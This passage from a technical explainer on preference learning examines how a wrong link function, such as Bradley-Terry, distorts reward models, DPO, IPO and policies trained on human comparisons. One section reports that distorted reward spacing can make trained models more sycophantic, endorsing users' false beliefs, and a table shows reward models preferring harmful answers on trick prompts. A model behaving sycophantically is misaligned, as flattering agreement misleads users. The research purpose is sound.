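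A wrong posterior can do further harm in active querying, where an algorithm uses the current posterior to pick the most informative next pair for people to compare. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes a standard rule, which maximises the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, or the expected reduction in uncertainty about the parameters. This calculation assumes that the response model is right.

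*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) says the Bayesian model has an advantage because its posterior quantifies uncertainty directly instead of relying on large-sample theory, but this advantage also depends on the link function.

In the two-gap example, the expected information about the slope b from a pair with feature gap x is roughly proportional to x²F′(bx), where F is the logistic link. At a slope of 0.80, a pair with a gap of 3 is about three times as informative as one with a gap of 1, so the algorithm keeps selecting large-gap pairs. The fitted slope then falls to 0.72, and the prediction at the small gap drops from 69.1% to 67.3%, further from the true 75.0%. After 10,000 comparisons, the posterior is narrower than under the even mixture. Because the model fits the large-gap pairs perfectly, the sandwich correction disappears and the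 data show no sign of a problem. If the algorithm could choose any gap, it would settle on gaps of about 3.7, and the prediction at a gap of 1 would fall to 65.5%.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) found the same kind of harm in simulated choices between gambles and a sure outcome. When the model's utility function was right, adaptive questions reached the best fit faster than random ones. When the simulated people followed prospect theory, which the model couldn't represent, 100 adaptive questions led to worse predictions than 100 random ones. Larger departures from the model generally did more harm. The error here was in the utility function rather than the link, but the mechanism is the same.

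Sloman and colleagues found that assuming noisier choices reduced the harm. But in a preference model with a free slope, assuming a larger noise scale only changes the arbitrary unit of the scores, apart from the effect of the prior. Adding a lapse rate would have a real effect.

In simulations of moral choices, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found that Bayesian active querying consistently did best when noise affected only the responses, but lost that consistent advantage when the person's underlying preferences varied from one question to the next.

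Sloman and colleagues also suggest mixing in some exploratory questions. In the two-gap example, making one question in ten a small-gap comparison barely improves the prediction, which rises only from 67.3% to 67.6%, but it makes the error easy to detect. Of 10,000 comparisons, 1,000 would have the small gap, and people would choose the better response in about 750 of them instead of the predicted 676. That difference is more than five standard errors, enough to show that the logistic link doesn't fit.

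## How does a wrong link change a policy trained on the learned reward?

A wrong link changes a trained policy mainly by distorting the spacing between rewards. Picking the best of several responses uses only the order of their rewards, so a wrong link does no harm if it preserves that order. Training with a Kullback-Leibler penalty also uses the spacing. Adjusting the penalty weight β can correct for rewards that are all too large by the same factor, but not for differences that are distorted unevenly. The harm to the policy is slight in small examples, but can be large when a few responses have extreme rewards.

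### Order and spacing

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n responses from a base model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, ties aside, this multiplies the probability of each response by nU^(n−1), where U is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher. With n = 16, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and a median response almost disappears. These changes depend only on the ranking of the responses, not on the gaps between their scores. A wrong link therefore affects best-of-n sampling only if it changes the ranking, as it can when people compare only some of the pairs.

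For one prompt, the usual training objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and r(y) the reward of response y. The best policy is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β).

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give a short proof in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Taking logarithms of the formula for π\* gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(π, π\*). Since β log Z doesn't depend on π and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π\*, the objective for any other policy is β KL(π, π\*) below its maximum.

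The arbitrary zero point of each prompt's rewards doesn't affect the policy, because Z cancels any constant added to them. An error in the rewards' scale doesn't affect it either if β changes by the same factor. Developers who tune β to reach a chosen divergence from the reference make this correction automatically. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* uses both facts to learn a policy under a fixed divergence budget.

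### Three responses

Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards 0, 1 and 2, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. The weights e^r are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so C should get 67% of the probability.

Suppose people compare B with A and C with A, but never B with C. An analyst fits logistic scores to a very large number of their answers, so each fitted score is the log-odds of beating A. The analyst then rescales the scores so that B leads A by 1, which removes any scale error at that gap.

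| True link | Fitted scores of B and C | C's score after rescaling | Policy: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00, 2.00 | 2.00 | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% |
| Normal | 1.67, 3.76 | 2.25 | 7.6%, 20.5%, 71.9% |
| Cauchy | 1.10, 1.75 | 1.60 | 11.6%, 31.4%, 57.0% |

If the true link is normal, C beats A 97.7% of the time, and a fitted logistic model can match so few upsets only with a very large reward gap. If the true link is Cauchy, C beats A only 85.2% of the time, so the logistic model underestimates C's lead.

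Another value of β can bring C back to 66.5%, but the probabilities of A and B are then wrong. In the Cauchy case, A gets 6.2% instead of 9.0%, and B gets 27.3% instead of 24.5%. The best policy improves the objective by 0.309 over the reference, and the policies in the table lose only a modest part of that gain, 0.007 (about 2%) under the normal link and 0.019 (about 6%) under the Cauchy.

The error also depends on which pairs people compare. If they compared all three pairs equally often, symmetry would make the fitted scores equally spaced, and after rescaling the policy would be exactly right under any of these links. This result relies on the true rewards being equally spaced, which nobody can arrange in practice.

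With many prompts, the same β applies to gaps of different sizes. Suppose the two responses to one prompt are 1 unit apart, those to another are 3 units apart, and the analyst chooses β to give the right probabilities on the first prompt. On the second, the better response should get 95% of the probability, but it gets 98% if the true link is normal and 88% if it is Cauchy.

### The link inside DPO

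DPO has no separate reward model, but it makes the same assumption about the link. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the derivation. It starts from the formula above for the reward in terms of the best policy. The term β log Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from their difference. Under a link F, the probability that people choose y over y′ is then

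F(β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))).

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the observed choice, with the logistic sigmoid as F. Replacing the sigmoid with the cumulative normal would give a Thurstone version of DPO.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO has the same optimum as reward modelling followed by penalised training, even when Bradley-Terry is false, provided that the best-fitting rewards are finite. Their proof assumes that the policy can take any form, and in that setting switching to DPO leaves the distortion in the table unchanged. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that restricting the policy adds a further error, because DPO then finds the closest reward that the policy can express, in a KL projection weighted by how often people compared each pair. The trained policy can therefore depend on the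 choice of pairs even when the logistic link is right.

A larger network removes only the second kind of error. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds around each triangle of responses sum to zero, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the first kind of error by how far the sum is from zero. In the normal example, the log-odds are 1.67 for B over A, 1.67 for C over B and 3.76 for C over A. Under Bradley-Terry the last would equal the sum of the first two, 3.34, so the mismatch is 0.42.

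They also bound the harm to DPO's implied decisions. These are measured by how often the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference policy. This share falls short of the best possible by at most √(2E), where E is the excess logistic loss. In the earlier example with feature gaps of 1 and 3 and a Cauchy link, E was about 0.0055, so the bound allows a shortfall of about 10 percentage points. The actual shortfall is zero because the logistic fit orders every pair correctly. The wrong link mostly distorted the spacing between rewards, which this bound doesn't measure.

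Two sets of experiments vary the true link while the algorithm keeps assuming a logistic one. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* simulated choices from an average of two logistic curves shifted apart and trained on 1,000 comparisons. It measured the true reward at a fixed divergence from the reference policy, so errors in the learned reward's scale did not affect the result. DPO did well with no shift but steadily worse as the shift grew, while methods that estimate the link declined less. A small test with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in which a reward model supplied the true reward, showed the same pattern over four repetitions. The largest shift in the simulation is extreme. Under it, simulated raters choose the better response 56% of the time at a reward gap of 1 and 94% at a gap of 2, which is much further from logistic than the normal link is.

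*Sign-SZPO* (2025) compared training on choices generated with a linear link and with a logistic one. With the linear link, an online version of DPO, which assumes a logistic link, trained slowly or unstably and ended with a worse policy. A reward model followed by reinforcement learning also did worse. The mismatch may not explain the whole drop, because changing the link also changes how noisy the choices are. But a method that assumes no particular link performed about equally well in both cases, which suggests that the mismatch was the main cause.

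### When preferences are nearly certain

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raise a different objection to the logistic link. If people always prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry gap is infinite. The best policy then gives B no probability, whatever the value of β, so the penalty has no effect. They add that a small sample can easily be unanimous by chance. If people prefer A 80% of the time, three comparisons all go the same way 52% of the time.

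Their alternative is identity preference optimization (IPO). Their general objective is the average of Ψ(P(y over y′)) minus the usual penalty, where y comes from the policy and y′ comes from μ, the distribution that supplied the responses in the data. If Bradley-Terry holds and Ψ converts a probability to its log-odds, maximizing this objective gives the same policy as DPO. IPO leaves the probability unchanged, so the reward of a response is its average win rate against μ and can never exceed 1.

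In practice, IPO also trains directly on comparisons. Let h be the log of π(y)/π_ref(y) for the chosen response minus the same quantity for the rejected one. The IPO loss is (h − 1/(2β))², so each comparison moves h towards 1/(2β) instead of increasing it without limit. If people prefer A to B with probability p, and these are the only two responses, the average loss is lowest when h, calculated with A as the chosen response, equals (p − ½)/β. The table shows the probability that the best policy gives A, starting from a uniform reference. The two methods measure reward in different units, so their values of β aren't comparable.

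| People prefer A | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 57% |
| 99% | 61% | 62% |
| 99.99% | 72% | 62% |
| 100% | 100% | 62% |

The penalty in DPO weakens slowly as the observed preference rate approaches 100%. It still has an effect at 99.99% and fails completely only at exactly 100%. But when each pair gets one judgment, every observed rate is 0% or 100%, and only the network's shared weights and early stopping keep the reward gaps finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that separate reward models have been more robust because developers regularise them, which makes them underfit these extreme preferences, and that DPO loses this protection.

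Their experiments are toy problems with three or four responses. When A beat B, B beat C and A beat C once each, DPO put all the probability on A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. In a four-response example, one response beats each of the others 75% of the time, but DPO picked a different one, which beats one rival 99% of the time and loses to the other two 75% of the time. They attribute this to the 99% preference. If every pair is compared equally often, however, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by win rate, which is 69% for the first response and 50% for the one DPO picked (counting a response against itself as one half). DPO's choice must therefore have come from the sampling or the training.

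### The replies to IPO

Six of the IPO paper's seven authors also co-wrote *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which softens the IPO paper's conclusion. They argue that real preferences are almost never deterministic, so losses like DPO's behave reasonably well. They then tested several losses on a summarisation task, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. As training moved the policies away from the starting model, quality rose and then fell under every loss, and it peaked at a similar level and a similar divergence each time. IPO did best with β at about 1, and most of the other losses did best at about 10. In a second test, where another language model judged 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

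A Taylor expansion partly explains this. Near the reference policy, any smooth loss f acts like IPO with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. This ratio is one half for DPO, so DPO needs about twice the β of IPO for an equally strong penalty. The choice of link has other effects only further from the reference policy, where the tails of the loss matter.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the IPO loss keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities close to its reference value, but not the individual probabilities. Both responses could become much less likely while the ratio stays close to that value. DPO has the same weakness.

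The fixed target can also be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the rejected response is more than e^(1/(2β)) times as likely as the preferred one under the reference, it remains more likely under a policy with zero IPO loss. This threshold is 148 at β = 0.1 but only 1.65 at β = 1. The effect is partly intended when the penalty is strong, since any finite reward gap can fail to overturn a strong reference preference.

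IPO doesn't assume Bradley-Terry, but its target depends on which responses people compared. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the IPO optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference policy and the sampling distribution μ. In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, suppose the logistic link is true and μ draws A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. The win rates of A, B and C against μ are then 0.44, 0.66 and 0.83. If the analyst rescales them so that B leads A by 1, the policy gives C 61%, while DPO would recover the correct 67% from the same data. IPO is therefore a safer choice for someone who wants high win rates than for someone who wants to recover the spacing of an underlying reward.

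### Losses and the links they imply

Tang and colleagues treat DPO, IPO and SLiC (an earlier method with a hinge loss) as one family, and add losses from the classification literature. Each loss is a function of z, which is β times the log-ratio difference h. For a single pair, the z that minimises the average loss shows how that loss converts a choice probability into a gap.

| Loss | Method | Gap at 70% | Gap at 99% | Gap at 100% |
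|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log σ(z), logistic | DPO | 0.85 | 4.60 | infinite |
| −log Φ(z), normal | Thurstone version of DPO | 0.52 | 2.33 | infinite |
| (z − 1)², squared | IPO | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1 |
| max(0, 1 − z), hinge | SLiC | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| e^(−z), exponential | new variant | 0.42 | 2.30 | infinite |
| 1/(1 + e^z)², Savage | new variant | 0.85 | 4.60 | infinite |

Different losses can imply the same link. The exponential and Savage losses both give log-odds, up to a factor of two, so they imply a logistic link and differ from DPO only in how they weight conflicting pairs. IPO implies a linear link. The hinge loss gives a 70% preference the same reward gap as a 99% one, so for a single pair it shows which response is preferred but not how strongly.

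*Cal-DPO* (2024) lists working with general preference probabilities as a potential advantage of IPO and SLiC. Both methods can do this, but each still uses a fixed rule to convert probabilities into gaps between responses, and that rule shapes the policy. Other methods keep the logistic curve and change the margin. ODPO, for example, requires a larger gap where an external reward model assigns a larger difference in reward, as *AMaPO* (2025) describes. The policy's gaps then depend partly on that reward model, including any error in the link used to train it.

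### Agreement with false beliefs

Errors in the spacing between rewards can determine whether training makes a model more or less likely to endorse a user's false belief, a tendency called sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that penalised training raises the share of agreeing responses exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher among agreeing responses than among correcting ones. This average depends heavily on the highest rewards.

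An adaptation of one of their examples shows what a wrong link does. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses agree with the user, all with reward 1. The other half correct the user, and 95% of these are clumsy, with reward 0, while 5% are excellent, with reward 5. At β = 1, the best policy cuts agreement from 50% to 25%. Now suppose the true link is Cauchy, but an analyst fits logistic scores and rescales them as in the three-response example, with the clumsy corrections in place of A. The excellent corrections then score 2.46 instead of 5, and agreement rises to 64% instead of falling, even though the fitted scores rank the three kinds of response correctly.

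When β is large and training changes the policy only a little, the direction of the change depends on the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting responses. Shapira and colleagues try to predict this difference from the preferences alone, using the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. If the link is right, the reward difference and the average log-odds always have the same sign. They also give an example where the signs differ, using preferences that no logistic link can produce.

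In this example, responses A and B agree with the user, while C and D correct the user. The base policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%. The table shows how often each agreeing response beats each correcting one.

| | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| B | 35.6% | 98.0% |

The average log-odds, weighted by the base policy, are +0.316, so one would expect agreement to increase. But the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards are −0.274, 0.024, 0.145 and −0.281, and their mean is 0.066 lower for the agreeing responses than for the others. At β = 1, agreement therefore falls from 60% to 58%. A reward gap of +0.316 between the groups would have raised it to about 67%.

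The positive statistic comes almost entirely from B's 98% win rate against D (log-odds 3.89). Agreeing responses win only 48% of the mixed comparisons, so the fitted rewards are closer to the plain win rate than the statistic is. The link is also not the only problem. B usually beats D, D beats C 94% of the time, and C beats B 64% of the time, and no increasing link could fit this cycle.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the prediction still holds when the misfit is small. If all the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, a statistic of 0.316 guarantees a positive reward gap as long as the average error in those probabilities is below 2.8 percentage points. The average error in the counterexample is about 17 points.

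Developers can avoid the problem by measuring the gap directly in the learned rewards. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. The agreeing responses had a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

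## What if human choices do not follow any link on a score difference?

If no link fits people's choices, a fitted preference model still gives every option a score, but the score no longer measures what the model assumes. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry still ranks options by average win rate. This ranking is correct under strong stochastic transitivity, a much weaker condition than a link, but it can be wrong if the noise depends on the pair. If annotators want different things, the ranking can also fail to put the option with the highest average value first, and in some cases no estimator could identify that option from single comparisons.

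### Orderly choices that no link can produce

Strong stochastic transitivity means that a better option beats any third option at least as often as a worse one does. Every link model satisfies this, because the link function F is increasing. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) uses an example about four cars to prove that some choice probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but don't fit any link model.

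The proof uses a property that all link models share. Suppose car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4. Then s₁ − s₂ > s₃ − s₄, and adding s₂ − s₃ to both sides gives s₁ − s₃ > s₂ − s₄. Car 1 must therefore beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4.

Suppose a buyer compares four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and that car 1 is also the most comfortable, followed by 2, 3 and 4. The buyer always picks the more economical car if it travels at least 10 kilometres further per litre, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some noise. The buyer picks car 1 over car 2 in 75% of cases, car 3 over car 4 in 62.5%, and car 1 over car 3 in 87.5%, but always picks car 2 over car 4, because it travels 12 kilometres further per litre. No link model fits these choices. Since car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4, any such model requires car 1 to beat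 car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but 87.5% is less than 100%.

The best-fitting link model misses two of these four figures by about 6 percentage points each. Shah and colleagues extend the pattern to any number of items by dividing them into four groups that behave like the four cars. The average squared error of the best link model then stays above a fixed constant, however many items and comparisons there are. The proof covers every possible F, so estimating the link from data wouldn't help.

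The order of the cars is still correct, though. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons doesn't reverse the true order, by the same argument as before. Only the predicted probabilities and the spacing of the scores are wrong.

### What experiments on human choice found

Shah and colleagues cite experiments from psychology and economics as evidence that real choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but do not fit the link models. The strongest statement they quote is from the economists Ballinger and Wilcox, who found that the parametric link functions they tried were "soundly rejected", while strong stochastic transitivity "usually survives scrutiny".

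Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, tested six restrictions on choice probabilities using data on the common ratio effect, in which people change their preference between two gambles when the chances of winning in both shrink by the same factor. The data rejected all but two of the restrictions, one for pooled data and one for individuals. The data also rejected the parametric models of individual choice and every assumption tested about how people differ. These results are a reason to check the link in preference data, but they are not evidence that it fails there, because choosing between gambles is very different from comparing chatbot answers.

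Shah and colleagues also cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Elimination by aspects* (1972), but it is weaker support than it looks. In Tversky's theory, people discard options that lack some feature they want, and their choices can violate strong stochastic transitivity when two options are nearly alike.

### Noise that depends on the pair

Near-duplicates are common in preference data because developers sometimes make one response by editing another. Suppose answer A has a score of 0.1, an edited version A′ that corrects one error has 0.2, and an unrelated answer B has 0. The noise in comparing B with either of the others has a standard deviation of 1. A and A′ share nearly all their text, so most of the noise cancels when people compare them, leaving a standard deviation of 0.05. With normal noise, people choose A′ over A 98% of the time, A′ over B 58% and A over B 54%.

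These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A′ to beat B at least as often as A′ beats A. If people compare all three pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit also gets the order wrong. The average win rates are 78% for A′, 44% for B and 28% for A, so the fit puts B above A, although A has the higher score and people prefer it to B. A ranks below B because it was also compared with A′, its own improved version.

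### Noise that depends on the person

Now suppose all annotators agree on the scores and each follows a logistic link, but half are careful and half are hurried. At a score gap of t, the careful ones choose the better response with probability σ(3t), where σ is the logistic sigmoid, and the hurried ones with probability σ(0.5t). The last column of the table gives the predictions of a logistic link that matches the pooled rate at a gap of 1.

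| Score gap | Careful | Hurried | Pooled | Logistic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 62.2% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 73.1% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| 4 | 99.999% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 99.5% |

The pooled curve isn't logistic, because its log-odds grow by a factor of only 1.4 when the gap doubles from 1 to 2, instead of doubling too. At large gaps, nearly all the upsets come from the hurried group. A lapse rate is the extreme case, where some answers have a slope of zero. The pooled curve is still increasing and symmetric, so it is a valid link with heavier tails, and everything in the earlier sections about a wrong link applies to it.

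This depends on assigning annotators to pairs at random. If the careful group compares A with B and the hurried group compares B with C, two score gaps of 1 produce choice rates of 95% and 62%, and a logistic fit estimates the first gap as six times the second. One remedy is to estimate each rater's reliability along with the scores. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) mentions a 2013 extension of Bradley-Terry that does this.

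### Annotators who want different things

Differences in people's values are harder to handle than differences in their care, because each response no longer has one true score. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat them as a case of hidden context, which is anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the model. They show that ranking options by average win rate, as Bradley-Terry does, is equivalent to the Borda count voting rule.

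They also show that if each annotator chooses without noise, an option's Borda count is its average percentile in the annotators' personal rankings. An annotator who strongly prefers one option to another therefore has no more influence than one who barely prefers it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2, but 80% of the comparisons go against the information, so the fitted model gives it the lower score. The researchers don't think that accounting for the strength of preferences is always better, because a system that caters to the people with the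 most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Fitting one model to annotators who disagree can let a majority outvote a minority, but it can also rank a minority's favorite first. Suppose 51% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another 48% rank them B, C, A, and 1% rank them C, B, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, and A also has the highest average value if its supporters care enough. But B beats C 99% of the time, which gives B an average win rate of 74% against A's 51%, so the fitted model ranks B first. If A's supporters all falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would have the highest average win rate by a narrow margin. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known for rewarding this kind of misreporting.

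One experiment tested the effect of hidden context on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. Three reward models were trained, one on each part of the data and one on both. The experiment then measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
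|---|---|---|
| Helpful data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of one number, and the test uses a very low percentile of that distribution. A helpful but harmful answer gets a wide distribution, so its score at that percentile is low. When the test did not use the low percentile, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary combined model did.

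### How much average value a single score can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result can be. In their model every user chooses exactly according to Bradley-Terry, but with personal utilities between 0 and 1. A user picks A over B with probability σ(k(u_A − u_B)), where k measures how decisive users are. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

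(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)),

even with unlimited users. This is 1.3 for k = 2 and 5.0 for k = 10.

An example based on their proof shows why. Let k = 10, and suppose 31.6% of users give A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 68.4% give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.1. The first group nearly always chooses A, and the second group chooses A 27% of the time, so A wins 50% of its comparisons overall. Comparisons between any two other responses also split evenly. The data therefore don't distinguish A from the other responses, although A's average utility is 0.316 and theirs is 0.068.

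This happens because the link is curved. The first group's preference is ten times as strong as the second group's, but it moves the choice probability only about twice as far from 50%. If the link for individual choices were linear, the pooled probability would be ½ plus a multiple of the difference in average utility, and win rates would rank the responses correctly. The loss is also smaller when users are less decisive, because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps. At k = 2, for example, users choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 only 88% of the time.

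Reward modelling followed by policy training has a worse guarantee than this minimum. If nothing keeps the policy close to its reference, the distortion is at least about k when k is large, and at most the square of the minimum. If the divergence from the reference policy is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially in k. DPO is equivalent to reward modelling followed by policy training in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time, achieves the minimum in every case the analysis covers.

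The exponential result needs an extreme data set. Suppose k = 10, and nearly all users give responses A, B and C utilities of 0.1, 0 and 1, while 2 in 10,000 give them 0, 1 and 0. C beats both A and B almost always, but the minority makes B's win rate against C slightly higher than A's. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the fitted model ranks B above A. A policy that must keep C rare will then favour B, whose average utility is one five-hundredth of A's. This happens only if A and B are each compared with C about 21,000 times for every time they are compared with each other. The example illustrates a risk of collecting comparisons against responses that the policy can't produce, but it doesn't estimate a typical loss.

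### Cycles

No increasing link can fit cycles, which violate even weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Tversky argued in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) that inconsistency alone can't explain such violations. If one person has fixed scores and symmetric noise, the higher-scoring option wins more than half the time. Psychologists still disagree about whether his experiments and later ones show real cycles in individual preferences.

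Pooled data can contain cycles even if no annotator's preferences do. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Every response wins half its comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% where the true figure is 67%. The same can happen with one person whose priorities change from day to day.

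Lee and Chen tested a model that does not assume transitivity. It gives each pair its own log-odds but limits how complex the full table of log-odds can be. On professional matches in the strategy game StarCraft II, the model predicted 76.6% of held-out results correctly, compared with 71.3% for Bradley-Terry. On men's professional tennis, Bradley-Terry did slightly better, 65.8% to 65.2%.

They report that 70% of all triplets of StarCraft players violate stochastic transitivity. They mean strong stochastic transitivity, so most of these triplets need not be cycles. The figure also comes from fitted probabilities, and only 1.9% of the pairs of players in the training data had played each other. The better predictions are stronger evidence than this figure. Neither data set involves human judgments of text, where a cycle would require people to weigh different qualities in different comparisons.

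### Systematic bias

Bias can distort the scores even when choices follow a link exactly. Suppose annotators judge long answers as if they were 0.5 units better than they are. Their choices can still follow a link, but the score behind them includes a bonus for length. No test of the link would detect this bias, because a good fit shows only that some set of scores explains the choices.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much such errors affect the inferred reward in general. It studies demonstrations, where a person acts and the analyst infers the reward parameters θ by maximum likelihood under an assumed model of how people act. It measures the error in that model by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the person's true behaviour.

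Hong and colleagues first show that a nearly correct model of the human can still lead to a large error in the inferred θ. For any data set, any assumed model and any task with continuous actions, there is a possible human whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, in every situation and for every reward, and for whom the data are the most likely actions. Yet the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half its largest possible value. The construction adds a spike of probability at exactly the actions in the data set. The spikes are narrow enough to hardly affect the divergence, but the likelihood depends only on the observed actions. Hong and colleagues consider such a human unlikely in practice.

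Because a comparison has only two outcomes, a small divergence means that the predicted choice probability is nearly right. The predicted score difference can still be far off, because the link is flat in its tails. If the true probability is 99.99% and the model predicts 99.9%, the divergence is only 0.0007, but the score difference under a logistic link is off by 2.3 units.

The positive result requires that the data identify a single best θ, and that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in θ, meaning that it bends downwards with a curvature of at least c. Then

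expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence at the true θ.

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the parameters with the smallest divergence from the true behaviour. Divergence cannot be negative, so moving from the true θ to the fitted θ lowers it by at most its value at the true θ. Because of the curvature, the reduction is also at least c/2 times the squared distance between the true and fitted θ, which gives the bound. Hong and colleagues place the concavity condition on both the assumed model and the real human, but this argument needs it only for the assumed model.

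In the earlier example with a Cauchy link and feature gaps of 1 and 3, the logistic model's average divergence at the true slope of 1 is 0.013, and the average curvature between the true and fitted slopes is at least 0.30. The bound therefore limits the error in the slope to about 0.30, and the actual error is 0.20. Part of that error is only a difference in units, which is included in the theorem's error even though a developer could correct it by changing β. The bound is weak when scores are far apart, because c is then small. For a logistic link with gaps of up to 4, 2/c is about 113.

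Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in simulation and found that a small divergence went with a small reward error in each case. In three small grid worlds, the unknown θ was the reward for reaching a goal, and the simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, θ was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated players misjudged their engines or were still learning.

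They then collected landings from ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They trained a program to imitate the pooled landings and treated it as the true human. The reward error fell as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation. This is encouraging, but θ was a single number, and the experiment tested only one sequence of assumed models, which was designed to end at the correct one.

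### Known irrationalities and misjudged options

Real biases may be large. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with several known biases, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an illusion of control. They computed the exact Bayesian posterior over the reward, usually in small random decision problems. When the analyst wrongly assumed noisy but unbiased choices, the posterior could predict the true reward worse than the prior did. The posterior often predicted it much better when the analyst assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength.

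This doesn't contradict the linear bound, which guarantees little when the divergence is large. The two papers also measure different things. Chan and colleagues use log loss, which heavily penalises a posterior that is confident and wrong.

They also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the analyst models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed about half the information needed to identify their reward. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost none, because they behaved much the same way whatever their reward was.

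The analyst can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a preference for flashy packaging and high prices.

Freedman and colleagues sorted such mistakes into five classes and simulated each in four grid worlds. In one class, the robot assumes the person had fewer options than they did, and in another it assumes they had more. In both classes, the person's best option is in the actual set and the assumed set. Swapping these two sets turns a harmful case in one class into an equally helpful case in the other, so the average harm across both classes is zero.

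The worst class arises when the robot's set includes the best option but the person's does not, and the person's set includes options that the robot's lacks. The person can then choose the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot infers the opposite of the truth. The average loss was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's set also included everything the person had considered. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few.

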